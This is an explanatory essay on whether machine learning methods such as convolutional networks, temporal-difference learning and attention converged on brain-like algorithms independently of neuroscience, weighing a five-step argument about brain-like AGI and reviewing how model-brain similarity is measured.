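# Machine learning methods that converged on brain-like algorithms without neuroscience

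## The argument and the background it needs

Several machine learning methods that engineers built for practical reasons later turned out to resemble a mechanism in the brain, or a neuroscientist's model of one. For example, engineers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017 to translate between languages. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) write that it "was developed without the brain in mind". Their paper, *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation*, shows that the equations of a modified transformer come very close to those of an existing model of the hippocampus, a brain region that handles memory and navigation.

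Biologists would call this convergence, which is when two systems separately develop similar solutions to a similar problem, as birds and bats did with wings. Some people base a forecast on it.

### The argument in five steps

The forecast concerns brain-like AGI, which is artificial general intelligence (software that can work out unfamiliar problems across many fields, as people do) running on learning and inference algorithms similar in principle to the human brain's. The reasoning goes like this:

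1. Engineers developed some successful machine learning methods independently of neuroscience.
2. Those methods resemble the brain in ways that matter for intelligence.
3. The resemblance arises because hard problems have few good solutions, so that separate searches tend to end in the same place.
4. The same will hold for the pieces of brain-like AGI that are still missing.
5. So neuroscience is not rate-limiting for brain-like AGI. Its pace does not set the arrival date, and speeding it up would not bring the result sooner.

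Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, defends most of this with few reservations. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell (2022) credits nearly all important progress in deep learning to better use of graphics chips and to "directly or accidentally reverse engineering key brain principles". He uses "reverse engineering" loosely, in the sense that early aircraft builders copied birds' wings but not their feathers. He argues from physics that evolution pushed brains to the limit of computational efficiency, so a technology that keeps getting more efficient has to move towards the same designs. Not all of his examples support premise 1, because only methods developed without borrowing from biology count as convergence. He lists the attention mechanism of transformers next to a type of artificial neuron that, by his own account, researchers took straight from biology.

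Premise 1 is therefore a claim about particular features. It depends on whether the inventors of a given method took the feature in question from findings about the brain. Neural networks as a whole are not independent of neuroscience, since they go back to a 1943 model of nerve cells by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Gershman (2024) reviewed the history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas moved mostly from AI to neuroscience. He adds, in a passage that *The promise of NeuroAI* quotes, that algorithms tuned to engineering problems "frequently turn out to be successful models of brain function".

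A good deal of data supports the second premise. For example, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that language and vision models that perform better also match brain recordings better. It is harder to judge what such a match implies about intelligence, because a correlation with brain activity can leave open how either system works.

Premise 3 has to show that convergence is something close to a general rule, not a list of coincidences. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical version, in which hard tasks have few minimal solutions and convergence is close to inevitable. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the strong form of the idea, pointing to systematic differences between perceptual systems. Even if good solutions are rare, it's not obvious that this helps the argument. Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*,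 also start from a vast space of designs in which very few work, and they conclude that researchers should study the brain because it is the only working example we have. When few designs work, two successful searches are more likely to agree, but each search also takes longer. The conclusion therefore depends on engineering search (the combined trial and error of researchers, training runs and automated methods) being fast enough that the extra time doesn't matter.

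Premise 4 is an induction from a skewed sample. The record of convergence includes only methods that engineers have already found, so it excludes whatever is still missing. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which grew out of an August 2025 workshop convened by the US National Science Foundation, names three gaps in current AI: it cannot interact with the physical world, its learning produces brittle systems, and it wastes energy and data. The report proposes principles from neuroscience for each gap. Engineers may close these gaps without neuroscience, but their past successes on other problems are only indirect evidence that they will.

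There is also a small gap between steps 4 and 5. If engineering can find every missing piece unaided, neuroscience is unnecessary. It could still be useful, since a discovery about the cortex might save engineers ten years of search. Getting from "unnecessary" to "not rate-limiting" requires the further premise that engineering will find the pieces about as soon without neuroscience as with it.

Forecasts and safety plans both depend on whether the argument works. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, thinks that even if somebody must reverse-engineer the brain first, understanding its learning algorithms well enough might take five years or a hundred, and nobody can rule out either. He therefore rejects the confidence of a popular view, described in his *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), that brain-like AGI is probably centuries away because the brain is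 so complicated. If engineering alone can reach the same algorithms, slow progress in neuroscience does not mean that brain-like AGI is far off, and safety researchers who wait for neuroscience to mature before preparing could start too late. Byrnes wishes that people would stop working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms until safety research is much further along, but a pause among neuroscientists would gain little time if machine learning laboratories were about to find the same details by accident.

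### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. One common choice of f returns the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the weights are 0.5 and −1, and the constant is 0, then the total is −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0. If the first weight is 1 instead, the neuron outputs 1. A network has many such neurons arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. The pattern of activity that an input produces in a layer is the network's representation of that input. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

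The weights usually start out random and the outputs are garbage. Training improves them by means of a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's output was. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose very slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

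w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step over enormous numbers of examples. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing all the slopes at once, works backwards from the output layer to the input. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience.

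A transformer is a network for processing sets or sequences of items, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. Whittington and colleagues use the example "the cat sat on the mat" with "on" missing. Each position produces three lists of numbers: a query, which describes what information would be useful there, a key, which describes what information the position holds, and a value, which is the information itself. Attention compares each query with all the keys and returns an average of the values, weighted towards the best matches. The query at the gap might match nouns and verbs, so that "cat", "sat" and "mat" dominate the average, and further processing turns the result into a guess at the missing word. Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so engineers attach a position code to every item. Whittington and colleagues brought the transformer close to a model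 of the hippocampus largely by changing these codes.

### The brain

A biological neuron is a cell that receives chemical signals, called neurotransmitters, through branches called dendrites. Some of these signals excite it and others inhibit it. When it is excited enough, it fires, sending an electrical pulse down a long fibre called the axon. The ends of the axon release neurotransmitters onto other cells at junctions called synapses. The human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine. Brains learn largely by strengthening and weakening synapses, so synaptic strength is the nearest biological counterpart to a weight.

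The two kinds of neuron have little else in common. Biological neurons come in many types and carry information in the rate and pattern of their pulses. Neuromodulators, which are slower and more diffuse chemical signals, alter how whole regions behave over seconds or minutes. A modern network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. So anyone who says that a machine learning method resembles the brain has to mean at some level above individual neurons, and has to say which level.

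A few brain regions come up often in this field. The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet and supports perception, language, planning and deliberate movement. The hippocampus lies along the cortex's inner edge and stores memories of events and places. The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep inside the brain that help select actions and learn from reward, with the neuromodulator dopamine as a key signal. Their main input area is the striatum. The cerebellum, at the back, takes up about a tenth of the brain's volume but contains more than half of its neurons. Lower down, the brainstem and the hypothalamus control reflexes and regulate bodily needs such as hunger.

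### Learning algorithms and what they learn

The definition of brain-like AGI does not depend on how its builders found the algorithms. A team that learned them by studying the cortex and a team that found them by trial and error would both have built brain-like AGI. If the term covered only deliberate copies of the brain, the five-step argument would fail by definition. A brain-like AGI also need not reproduce individual cells or any particular person's knowledge.

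That last exclusion depends on Byrnes's distinction between a learning algorithm and the content it learns. Byrnes says that a part of the brain "learns from scratch" if its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and improve only through learning during the animal's life. The genes still supply rules for changing connections and producing outputs, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as the speed of learning. Byrnes hypothesizes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, but not the brainstem or hypothalamus.

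Learned content is far more complicated than the algorithm that produces it. A trained image network contains a huge variety of pattern detectors that no human designed, yet gradient descent, the algorithm that produced them, can be written in one line of algebra. Byrnes expects the same of the brain. His most interesting reason is that human brains invented quantum mechanics, which looks like nothing in the environment where they evolved. He can see how an algorithm built on very general regularities (patterns recur, things consist of other things) might eventually do this, but not how a collection of countless special-purpose tricks would. He grants that the brain's wiring plan may be intricate, with some 180 distinguishable areas in the cortex alone. But he argues that engineers could copy much of it from published anatomy, and that not all of it can be essential, since some infants recover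 fully from brain damage.

Many scientists would reject this picture. Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists see the mind as a collection of specialised modules, each innately designed. A reader of Byrnes's post raised the more concrete objection that even in animals that have never seen anything, neurons in the visual cortex respond selectively to lines at particular angles. Byrnes replied that built-in biases towards certain patterns are compatible with learning from scratch. Convolutional networks, a type of image network whose wiring favours local patterns, have such a bias and still begin with random weights. This reply is correct about biases in general, but it is less successful at explaining how cells could be tuned before any visual experience. Byrnes's fallback is that learning can begin in the womb, perhaps from spontaneous waves of activity in the retina.

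If Byrnes is even roughly right, the five-step argument becomes easier to believe in one respect, because engineers would only have to find the algorithm and training would supply the rest. But premise 2 would also need stronger evidence. Researchers mostly compare networks and brains by their representations, which are largely learned content, and two quite different algorithms might well learn similar content from the same world.

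The argument also doesn't extend easily to the parts of the brain that don't learn from scratch. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, such as the rat's appetite for salt, which grows after repeated bouts of dangerous salt deprivation. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes estimates that fully describing the human drives would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, which Cannell thought reasonable. These drives fit the circumstances of one lineage of animals, and premise 3 gives no reason to expect an engineer to arrive at them independently, so a machine could learn the way the brain does and still have quite different drives.

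### Three claims that people run together

The argument's conclusion is that brain-like AGI needs no further neuroscience. People often confuse this with the claims that AI in general needs no neuroscience and that existing AI resembles the brain.

In The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano argues that AI will go on succeeding while it drifts away from neuroscience. He finds transformers strikingly unlike brains. They lack the recurrent loops that let a brain carry recent information forward in its activity, and they mark the order of words with tags, whereas a brain relies on changes over time. Attention also multiplies one set of activities by another, which he considers awkward for neurons to carry out. On this view, the success of transformers is excellent evidence that AI can do without neuroscience, but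 it has no bearing on how soon anyone will build a brain-like machine, because a transformer isn't a step towards one.

A method can also be brain-like because it drew on neuroscience. Convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex partly because their design follows what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the brains of cats. Someone who took that case as typical would expect the next brain-like method to depend on a new discovery about the brain. A defender of the five-step argument can accept this history, since the conclusion is only about *further* neuroscience and engineers keep what they have already borrowed. But the defender cannot cite the general success of AI as support, because that success counts towards brain-like AGI only to the extent that the successful systems are brain-like in the respects that brain-like AGI would need.

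## Which methods were developed without neuroscience

Premise 1, that engineers developed some successful methods independently of neuroscience, is hard to call simply true or false, because most inventors of learning algorithms knew something about the brain but hardly any copied it closely. It helps to sort methods by how independent of neuroscience they were.

A method *copies* the brain if its inventor took the feature from a particular finding, such as a recording from neurons. The finding must be older than the method, and the inventor's paper usually cites it. With *loose inspiration*, the inventor had some brain mechanism in mind but chose the details for other reasons. The main evidence for this is what inventors say about their own work. Methods that draw on *psychology only* came from studies of how animals or people behave, with no data on what happens inside the head. The rest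 have *no traceable link*. The best evidence for that is an account of where the idea did come from, because a missing citation proves little. Inventors' accounts can mislead, since they often date from decades later. Dates are more reliable, but they can only rule out a source by showing that it came after the method.

### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks are the standard example of AI borrowing from the brain. Around 1960 Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They described *simple cells*, which respond to a pattern such as a bar of light in one position, and *complex cells*, which respond to a similar pattern even if it shifts slightly. They proposed a hierarchy in which simple cells feed complex cells, which feed other cells that respond to more complicated features.

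In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) turned this hierarchy into a working network. It alternates layers of "S-cells", which correspond to simple cells, with layers of "C-cells", which correspond to complex cells. Each C-cell takes input from a group of S-cells that detect the same feature at neighbouring positions. It responds strongly if any one of them does, so a small shift of the image makes little difference to it. After several such stages, the cells in the last layer respond to a shape wherever it appears. Fukushima plainly copied this part of the design from the biological hierarchy, though he knew there was some doubt about it because experiments had found signals that reach complex cells without passing through simple cells.

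The network's other important feature, now called weight sharing, has a weaker basis in neuroscience. All the S-cells that detect one feature have identical input weights, shifted across the image. To keep the weights identical during learning, Fukushima's procedure picks the most active cell as a representative, strengthens its connections, and gives every other cell in the group the same change. He wrote that nobody knew whether real synapses behave like this. In support he cited the optic tectum, a visual area in fish and amphibians. If an adult animal loses half of it, the fibres growing back from the eye form a complete, orderly map compressed onto the remaining half. He later told *Asian Scientist*, in "The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight", that this regrowth had inspired his method. But regrowth shows only that nerve fibres can keep their order, not that many cells learn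 identical weights.

Gershman argues that weight sharing contradicted Hubel and Wiesel's data. Their 1959 paper reported that the receptive fields of simple cells (the patches of the visual field that affect them) differ in shape and symmetry, and range in size from 4 to 10 degrees. In 1974 they reported that receptive fields get larger away from the centre of gaze. The later result is stronger evidence against weight sharing, because if size changes with position, the detectors in one part of the visual field can't be copies of those in another. Variety by itself is compatible with weight sharing, since a convolutional layer contains many groups of cells and each group can detect a different feature.

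The modern version came from Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), Le Cun, Boser and colleagues trained a network to read digits from American zip codes. In its first layer, 576 units scan the image for a single feature and share the same 26 weights instead of using 14,976 separate ones. The whole network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters. The group's stated design principle was that networks with fewer parameters are more likely to handle new examples correctly. They credit weight sharing to a 1986 chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, remark that their alternating layers are reminiscent of Fukushima's, and don't cite Hubel and Wiesel. They also give a second practical reason for sharing weights, later repeated by LeCun and Bengio in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*: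 a detector that works in one part of an image will probably work elsewhere.

LeCun told Tom Mitchell, in the podcast *Machine Learning*, that Hubel and Wiesel's work and Fukushima's network had both inspired him, although the group's 1989 citations don't suggest a debt to Hubel and Wiesel. He said his doctoral project already imitated the visual cortex with layers of locally connected units, but those units did not share weights. He added weight sharing later because shifting an image does not change what it shows. So the layers and local connections of convolutional networks come from the brain, while weight sharing, which made the networks easier to train, owes far more to engineering.

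### Temporal-difference learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, which may arrive long after the actions that earned them. Temporal-difference learning addresses this delay by learning from changes in the program's own predictions. If a chess program rates its chance of winning at 70 per cent and, one move later, at 40 per cent, it can lower its rating of the earlier position without waiting for the end of the game.

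Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning from the late 1970s onwards. Barto told *Communications of the ACM* that it is based on animal learning theory, "where predictors of reward act as reward themselves". For example, a sound that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding itself. He added that the data linking the method to dopamine did not exist at the time. This matches NSF's chronology, which dates the temporal-difference account of animal conditioning to 1981 and the connection to dopamine neurons to 1995. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) lists a 1997 paper on dopamine among the sources that inspired reinforcement learning, but that paper appeared too late to have inspired temporal-difference learning.

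Sutton was, however, building on the ideas of Harry Klopf, who had proposed in 1972 that each neuron treats its excitatory inputs as rewards and its inhibitory inputs as punishments. UMass Amherst's *Positive Reinforcement* (2025) likewise traces the project to a theory that neurons seek pleasure and avoid pain. "Psychology only" is still the closest label because this theory was a conjecture, not a finding.

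Others developed similar rules without thinking about animals. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used one to adjust its evaluations, apparently after a suggestion Claude Shannon had made about chess. Ian Witten published a temporal-difference rule for an adaptive controller in 1977, and Sutton and Barto came across it only in 1981, as they were finishing related work. Sutton (1988) noted that such methods had been in use for years but "remained poorly understood", and proved that they converge in special cases. Samuel's and Witten's work is better evidence for premise 1 than Sutton and Barto's.

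Gershman argues that the temporal-difference algorithm came from a slow clarification of the problem that a reward-seeking learner has to solve. He compares Sutton and Barto's first major paper on conditioning, from 1981, with a chapter they published in 1990. The two draw on largely the same experiments, but by his account only the second uses the algorithm. He reasons that if animal data had been enough to suggest it, it should have appeared in 1981. However, Sutton was already describing rules driven by successive predictions in 1978, and he and Barto regard their 1981 model as an instance of the method. Gershman's argument is stronger for the general algorithm. Sutton presented it as a method for prediction of any kind only in 1988, although the animal data that he and Barto drew on had hardly changed since 1981.

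A method's debt to psychology barely affects the five-step argument's conclusion about neuroscience, because conditioning experiments don't require anyone to look inside a brain. It weakens the claim of convergence more. Brains produce behaviour, so a rule designed to reproduce animal behaviour has already been fitted to the brain's output. When brain recordings later match such a rule, the match is less surprising than it would be for a rule devised for checkers.

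### Attention

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention to machine translation in a 2014 paper. Translation networks of the time compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, which worked badly for long sentences. In an account reproduced by Turing Post, Bahdanau says he first tried two cursors, one moving through the text in each language, but found this impractical. He then thought of letting the network learn where to put the cursor. He connects the idea to translation exercises at his middle school, in which the reader's gaze shifts back and forth between the texts, and doesn't mention any finding about the brain.

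Hassabis et al. count the same 2014 translation paper among the successes of ideas from neuroscience, arguing that attention can select from memory as well as from what the eyes see. Their case is stronger for certain image networks that take in a picture through a series of "glimpses", as an eye does. Zador and colleagues say that attention in the brain loosely inspired attention-based networks, but they too cite work on images, not the translation paper. Bengio is an author of both the translation paper and Zador's, so loose inspiration somewhere in the group is possible. Bahdanau's account is still more useful evidence, because it explains how the mechanism took the form it did.

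In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer. They kept attention but removed the recurrent network around it, largely so that computers could process all the words of a sentence in parallel. Removing recurrence made the design less like the brain.

### Three other lineages

*Self-supervised prediction* has no single inventor. Shannon used next-letter guessing around 1950 to measure how predictable English is, and speech-recognition engineers were predicting words from simple counts long before they used neural networks for it. This work did not obviously draw on neuroscience. But in 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word, and Hassabis et al. describe his type of network as directly inspired by neuroscience. Modern language models descend from both lines of work, so it is reasonable to say that their training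 target has "no traceable link" to neuroscience, but not that this is true of everything else about them.

*Distributional reinforcement learning* extends temporal-difference learning by predicting the whole range of possible future rewards and their probabilities, rather than just the average. Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos gave it its modern form in 2017. It seems to have come from the mathematics of decision-making under uncertainty, and researchers tested it against dopamine recordings only afterwards. But temporal-difference learning drew on psychology, so the distributional version does too, indirectly. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos also worked at DeepMind, whose founders treated building intelligence and understanding the brain as one project, so the three researchers were almost certainly aware of neuroscience.

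The *Hopfield network* of 1982 stores patterns and retrieves a whole pattern from a fragment. Its mathematics came from the physics of magnets, but it began as a model of neural memory, so it can't count as an engineering method that turned out to resemble the brain. When a later method such as attention matches a Hopfield network, the later method is the one developed without neuroscience.

| Method and feature | Main source | Degree |
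|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks: layers of local detectors | Recordings from cat visual cortex | Copying |
| Convolutional networks: weight sharing | The need for fewer parameters, with a hint from nerve regrowth | Loose inspiration at most |
| Temporal-difference learning | Animal conditioning, and separately checkers and control | Psychology only |
| Attention in translation | A bottleneck in translation networks | No traceable link |
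| Self-supervised prediction: the training target | Information theory and speech recognition | No traceable link |
| Distributional reinforcement learning: predicting the range of rewards | Decision theory, added to temporal-difference learning | No traceable link |
| Hopfield networks | Neural memory, with mathematics from physics | Loose inspiration |

### The case that neuroscience drove AI

Several prominent researchers would object that a table like this understates the brain's influence on machine learning. Hassabis et al. describe cases that it omits, including elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method that stops a network from forgetting an old task while it learns a new one. Its inventors used earlier imaging studies, which had shown that when an animal learns something, some of the strengthened synapses become less changeable, and that erasing them makes the animal forget. The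 method similarly slows changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task.

Another of their examples is experience replay, in which a game-playing program stores past moves and learns from them again later. They trace it to the theory that the hippocampus records events quickly and replays them to teach the cortex slowly. That origin is doubtful, because Long-Ji Lin described experience replay for reinforcement learning in 1992, three years before the earliest paper they cite on the theory. They also say that neuroscientists proposed the theory to solve a problem first noticed in artificial networks, which overwrite old knowledge when they learn tasks in sequence.

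The Stanford neuroscientist Surya Ganguli gives a longer list in *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence*. It includes Hopfield networks, temporal-difference learning, attention, and dropout, which switches off random units during training and which Ganguli links to the randomness of real neurons. He also says that retinotopy, the orderly mapping of the visual field onto the cortex, led to convolution. Retinotopy is a good reason to connect each unit to a small patch of the image, but not to make all the units identical. LeCun used local connections before he added weight sharing, which suggests that these were separate ideas.

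The disagreement is partly about what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis et al. include psychology and the study of behaviour. Under that definition, temporal-difference learning counts as a success for neuroscience. Gershman uses a narrower standard. He also argues that principles of computation are not obvious from brain data, so researchers need a theory before they can get ideas from the data. Those theories have mostly come from outside biology. For example, neuroscientists took their models of efficient coding from information theory and their models of memory from statistical physics. Gershman accepts that inspiration will always be loose, because nobody could transfer every detail, but he worries that "inspired by the brain" then means very little.

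His general argument goes too far if he means it as a rule, since Hubel and Wiesel had no mathematical theory of convolution, yet their hierarchy gave Fukushima most of his architecture. It fits recent exchanges between the two fields better. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues open *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) by saying that AI is defining new research directions in neuroscience, and Botvinick also co-wrote the 2017 review with Hassabis. Zador and colleagues concede that much of machine learning now follows its own path, building on methods inspired by old findings, and that only a minority of researchers bring in new findings. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), Ankit Patel of Baylor College of Medicine said that building powerful AI no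 longer requires insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power. The two camps agree more about the present than about the past, though Zador and colleagues regard the present as a missed opportunity.

If Gershman is right that ideas have flowed from engineering to neuroscience, premise 1 of the five-step argument gains support, but premise 2 becomes harder to defend. Neuroscientists who take their theories from engineering will tend to produce models of the brain that resemble engineering. Barto recalls that people who already knew temporal-difference learning looked at the dopamine experiments and recognised the algorithm. They may well have been right, but they interpreted the results through the theory. A match between a machine learning method and a model of the brain is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than a match with recordings, particularly when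 the modellers knew the method.

### A common ancestor

Nearly all of these methods, in their modern forms, run on networks of weighted units. That idea came from work on the brain by McCulloch and Pitts in 1943 and by Donald Hebb, who argued in 1949 that use strengthens neural pathways. One can therefore object that the methods' independence from neuroscience is always partial. Methods that start from a brain-like network may arrive at brain-like solutions because of that starting point, rather than because good solutions are rare.

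Evolution has the same complication. Birds and bats inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor, but biologists still call their wings convergent because that ancestor could not fly. The test is whether the particular feature was already present in what both sides inherited. The 1943 model contributed units that add up signals and switch on or off. The historian Matthew Cobb, quoted in Quanta Magazine, called it "complete rubbish" as biology. Nothing in the model implies attention, or learning from the difference between two predictions. Witten's temporal-difference rule updates a table of values, so it does not need a network.

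Defenders of independence add that engineers selected everything after the starting point for performance alone. LeCun's history offers some support. His group kept Fukushima's layers but replaced Fukushima's learning rule with backpropagation, which they thought better suited to classifying images. In an interview quoted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, LeCun says that neuroscience inspired some aspects of his models but that many components are "not at all inspired by neuroscience". He also told Mitchell that when neural networks fell out of fashion in the late 1960s, many researchers continued the same work under names such as "adaptive filters". The mathematics ended up being used in modems, where resemblance to a brain was irrelevant.

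Selection for performance explains why a design survived but not why anyone proposed it. LeCun, for example, tried local connections because he had read about the visual cortex. The argument from performance is therefore strongest for specific features with a documented origin outside neuroscience, such as attention in translation. It is weaker for general similarities between what networks and brains learn, since any two large collections of simple, adjustable units might develop similar detectors when exposed to similar images. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare brains with learning systems that don't use such units.

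## What it means for a network to resemble the brain

Premise 2 of the five-step argument is that certain machine learning methods resemble the brain in ways that matter for intelligence. "Resemble" can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others. Neuroscientists usually separate them with a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that one can describe any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. A child and a pocket calculator multiplying 12 by 15 solve the same problem, but they use different algorithms, since the child works with decimal digits and the calculator with binary ones. Their physical parts also differ, since neurons have little in common with transistors.

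The five-step argument requires the network and the brain to match in their algorithms, but not in their physical parts. Most of the available evidence concerns representations, which are easier to measure than algorithms.

### Kinds of resemblance

Two systems behave alike if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, ideally with the same mistakes. This is a match at Marr's top level, and very different processes can produce it. However, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that if two complete systems behave differently, something inside them must differ too.

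Two systems share a representation if the same inputs produce similar patterns of activity in both. Feather and colleagues count this as similarity at Marr's algorithmic level. This standard is a little too loose, because different steps can produce the same representation. Evidence for a shared algorithm has to include the steps and their intermediate results.

Saying that a network shares the brain's learning rule is a further claim, about how the connections change. Leutengger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*, trained one small convolutional network with four learning rules and compared the results with brain scans of three people looking at 720 images. The rules included backpropagation and a form of predictive coding, in which each connection changes according to a prediction error available nearby. In the inferior temporal cortex, an area that supports object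 recognition, these two networks matched the brain about equally well (0.017 for predictive coding and 0.020 for backpropagation, on a scale where 1 is perfect). This is weak evidence that the rules are interchangeable, because the scores are tiny and backpropagation did clearly better in a neighbouring area. But it shows why similar representations aren't enough to identify the brain's learning rule.

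Finally, a method can be mathematically equivalent to a neuroscientist's model. Whittington and colleagues' comparison of transformers with a model of the hippocampus comes close to this. Such an equivalence can be exact, while a comparison with brain recordings never is. But it leaves open whether the hippocampus works like the model, and if the model is wrong, the equivalence doesn't show that the method resembles the brain.

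### The encoding score

The most common measure of shared representation is the encoding score. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) used it in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* to compare DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer from Meta, with functional MRI scans of eight people who each viewed 10,000 photographs. These scans track blood flow, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

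The researchers show the same images to the model and record its activity in a table X, with one row per image and one column per unit. The brain responses go into a table Y, with one column per voxel. Ridge regression then looks for the weights W that best turn the first table into the second:

minimise ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, because a regression on thousands of units could otherwise fit the noise in the scans. The researchers fit W on four fifths of the images, predict the responses to the remaining fifth, and correlate the predictions with the real responses. They repeat this until each fifth has served as the test set. DINOv3's average score across voxels was 0.09, and its best voxel reached 0.45.

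Those numbers look low partly because brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model could not score 1. The noise ceiling estimates the best possible score. Researchers show each image several times, split the repeats into two halves, and correlate the average responses. If the halves correlate at r, the full set of repeats has a reliability of 2r/(1 + r), and the ceiling is the square root of that. With r = 0.5, the reliability is 0.67 and the ceiling is 0.82, so a model that scores 0.41 has reached half the ceiling. Feather and colleagues also correct for the noise that gets into W during fitting.

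A model can get a high encoding score even if its internal steps are quite different from the brain's. Suppose a neuron receives two brightnesses, a and b, adds them, and squares the total. A model with three units that compute a², b² and ab never adds a and b, but a weighted sum of its units, a² + 2ab + b², equals the neuron's response.

| Stimulus (a, b) | Model's units (a², b², ab) | Neuron's response | Use |
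|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | fitting |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | fitting |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 4 | fitting |
| (1, 2) | 1, 4, 2 | 9 | test |
| (3, 1) | 9, 1, 3 | 16 | test |
| (2, 3) | 4, 9, 6 | 25 | test |

With the penalty set to zero, regression on the first three rows gives the weights 1, 1 and 2. These predict 9, 16 and 25 for the test stimuli, so the encoding score is a perfect 1. However, the regression, rather than the model, did the neuron's addition. The model's first unit also cannot be recovered from the neuron, because the neuron responds with 25 to both (2, 3) and (3, 2), while the unit gives 4 for the first and 9 for the second. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams makes the general point that a good regression score means one system contains the information needed to reconstruct the other, which is different from organising the information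 in the same way.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, found the same problem in real networks. They replaced the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew, and checked whether the encoding score identified that design among six candidates. For most layers it did. But for some layers of ResNet18, a network with no feedback loops, a recurrent network scored highest. A neuroscientist who trusted the score would have concluded that the target had recurrent connections. The test was also much easier than one on a real brain, because the recordings had no noise and the correct design was among the candidates.

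### Comparing geometry and single units

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model with the brain without fitting weights. For every pair of images, researchers compute how different the two patterns of brain activity are, usually as 1 minus their correlation. They do the same for the model, then correlate the two sets of differences. The score is high if, for example, both systems respond similarly to two faces and very differently to a face and a house. In the example of the neuron that adds and squares, comparing distances would reveal the mismatch, since (2, 3) and (3, 2) produce the same response in the neuron but different responses in the model.

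Unit matching is stricter than regression because it pairs individual model units with individual neurons and measures how well each pair agrees, whereas a regression may combine hundreds of units to predict one neuron. Unit matching can therefore distinguish between models with similar encoding scores. *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* describes several models that predicted neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the primate brain about equally well, but in the hierarchical models each neuron corresponded to fewer internal variables.

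### When the measure decides the answer

These measures often disagree. In 2024 Soni and colleagues compared three of them across a collection of models. According to *Contravariance Theory*, ridge regression correlated with RSA at 0.73 and with centred kernel alignment, a close relative of RSA, at 0.67, while RSA and centred kernel alignment correlated with each other at 0.64. A correlation of 0.73 means that one score accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. That level of agreement is enough to separate very good models from very bad ones, but not to rank models with similar scores. Many models do score similarly. When Han and colleagues scored a wide range of networks against monkey recordings, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.03 in three of the four visual areas.

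The disagreement affects claims that matter for premise 2, including the claim that models become more brain-like as they get better at their tasks. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* collects conflicting reports on this claim. Scores on Brain-Score, a public ranking that relies heavily on regression, rose with accuracy at classifying images and then levelled off. A study that used RSA instead found that more complex models matched neural activity less well. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) reports that measures disagree even about which is closer to the neural recordings, a model or a deliberately altered copy of those recordings.

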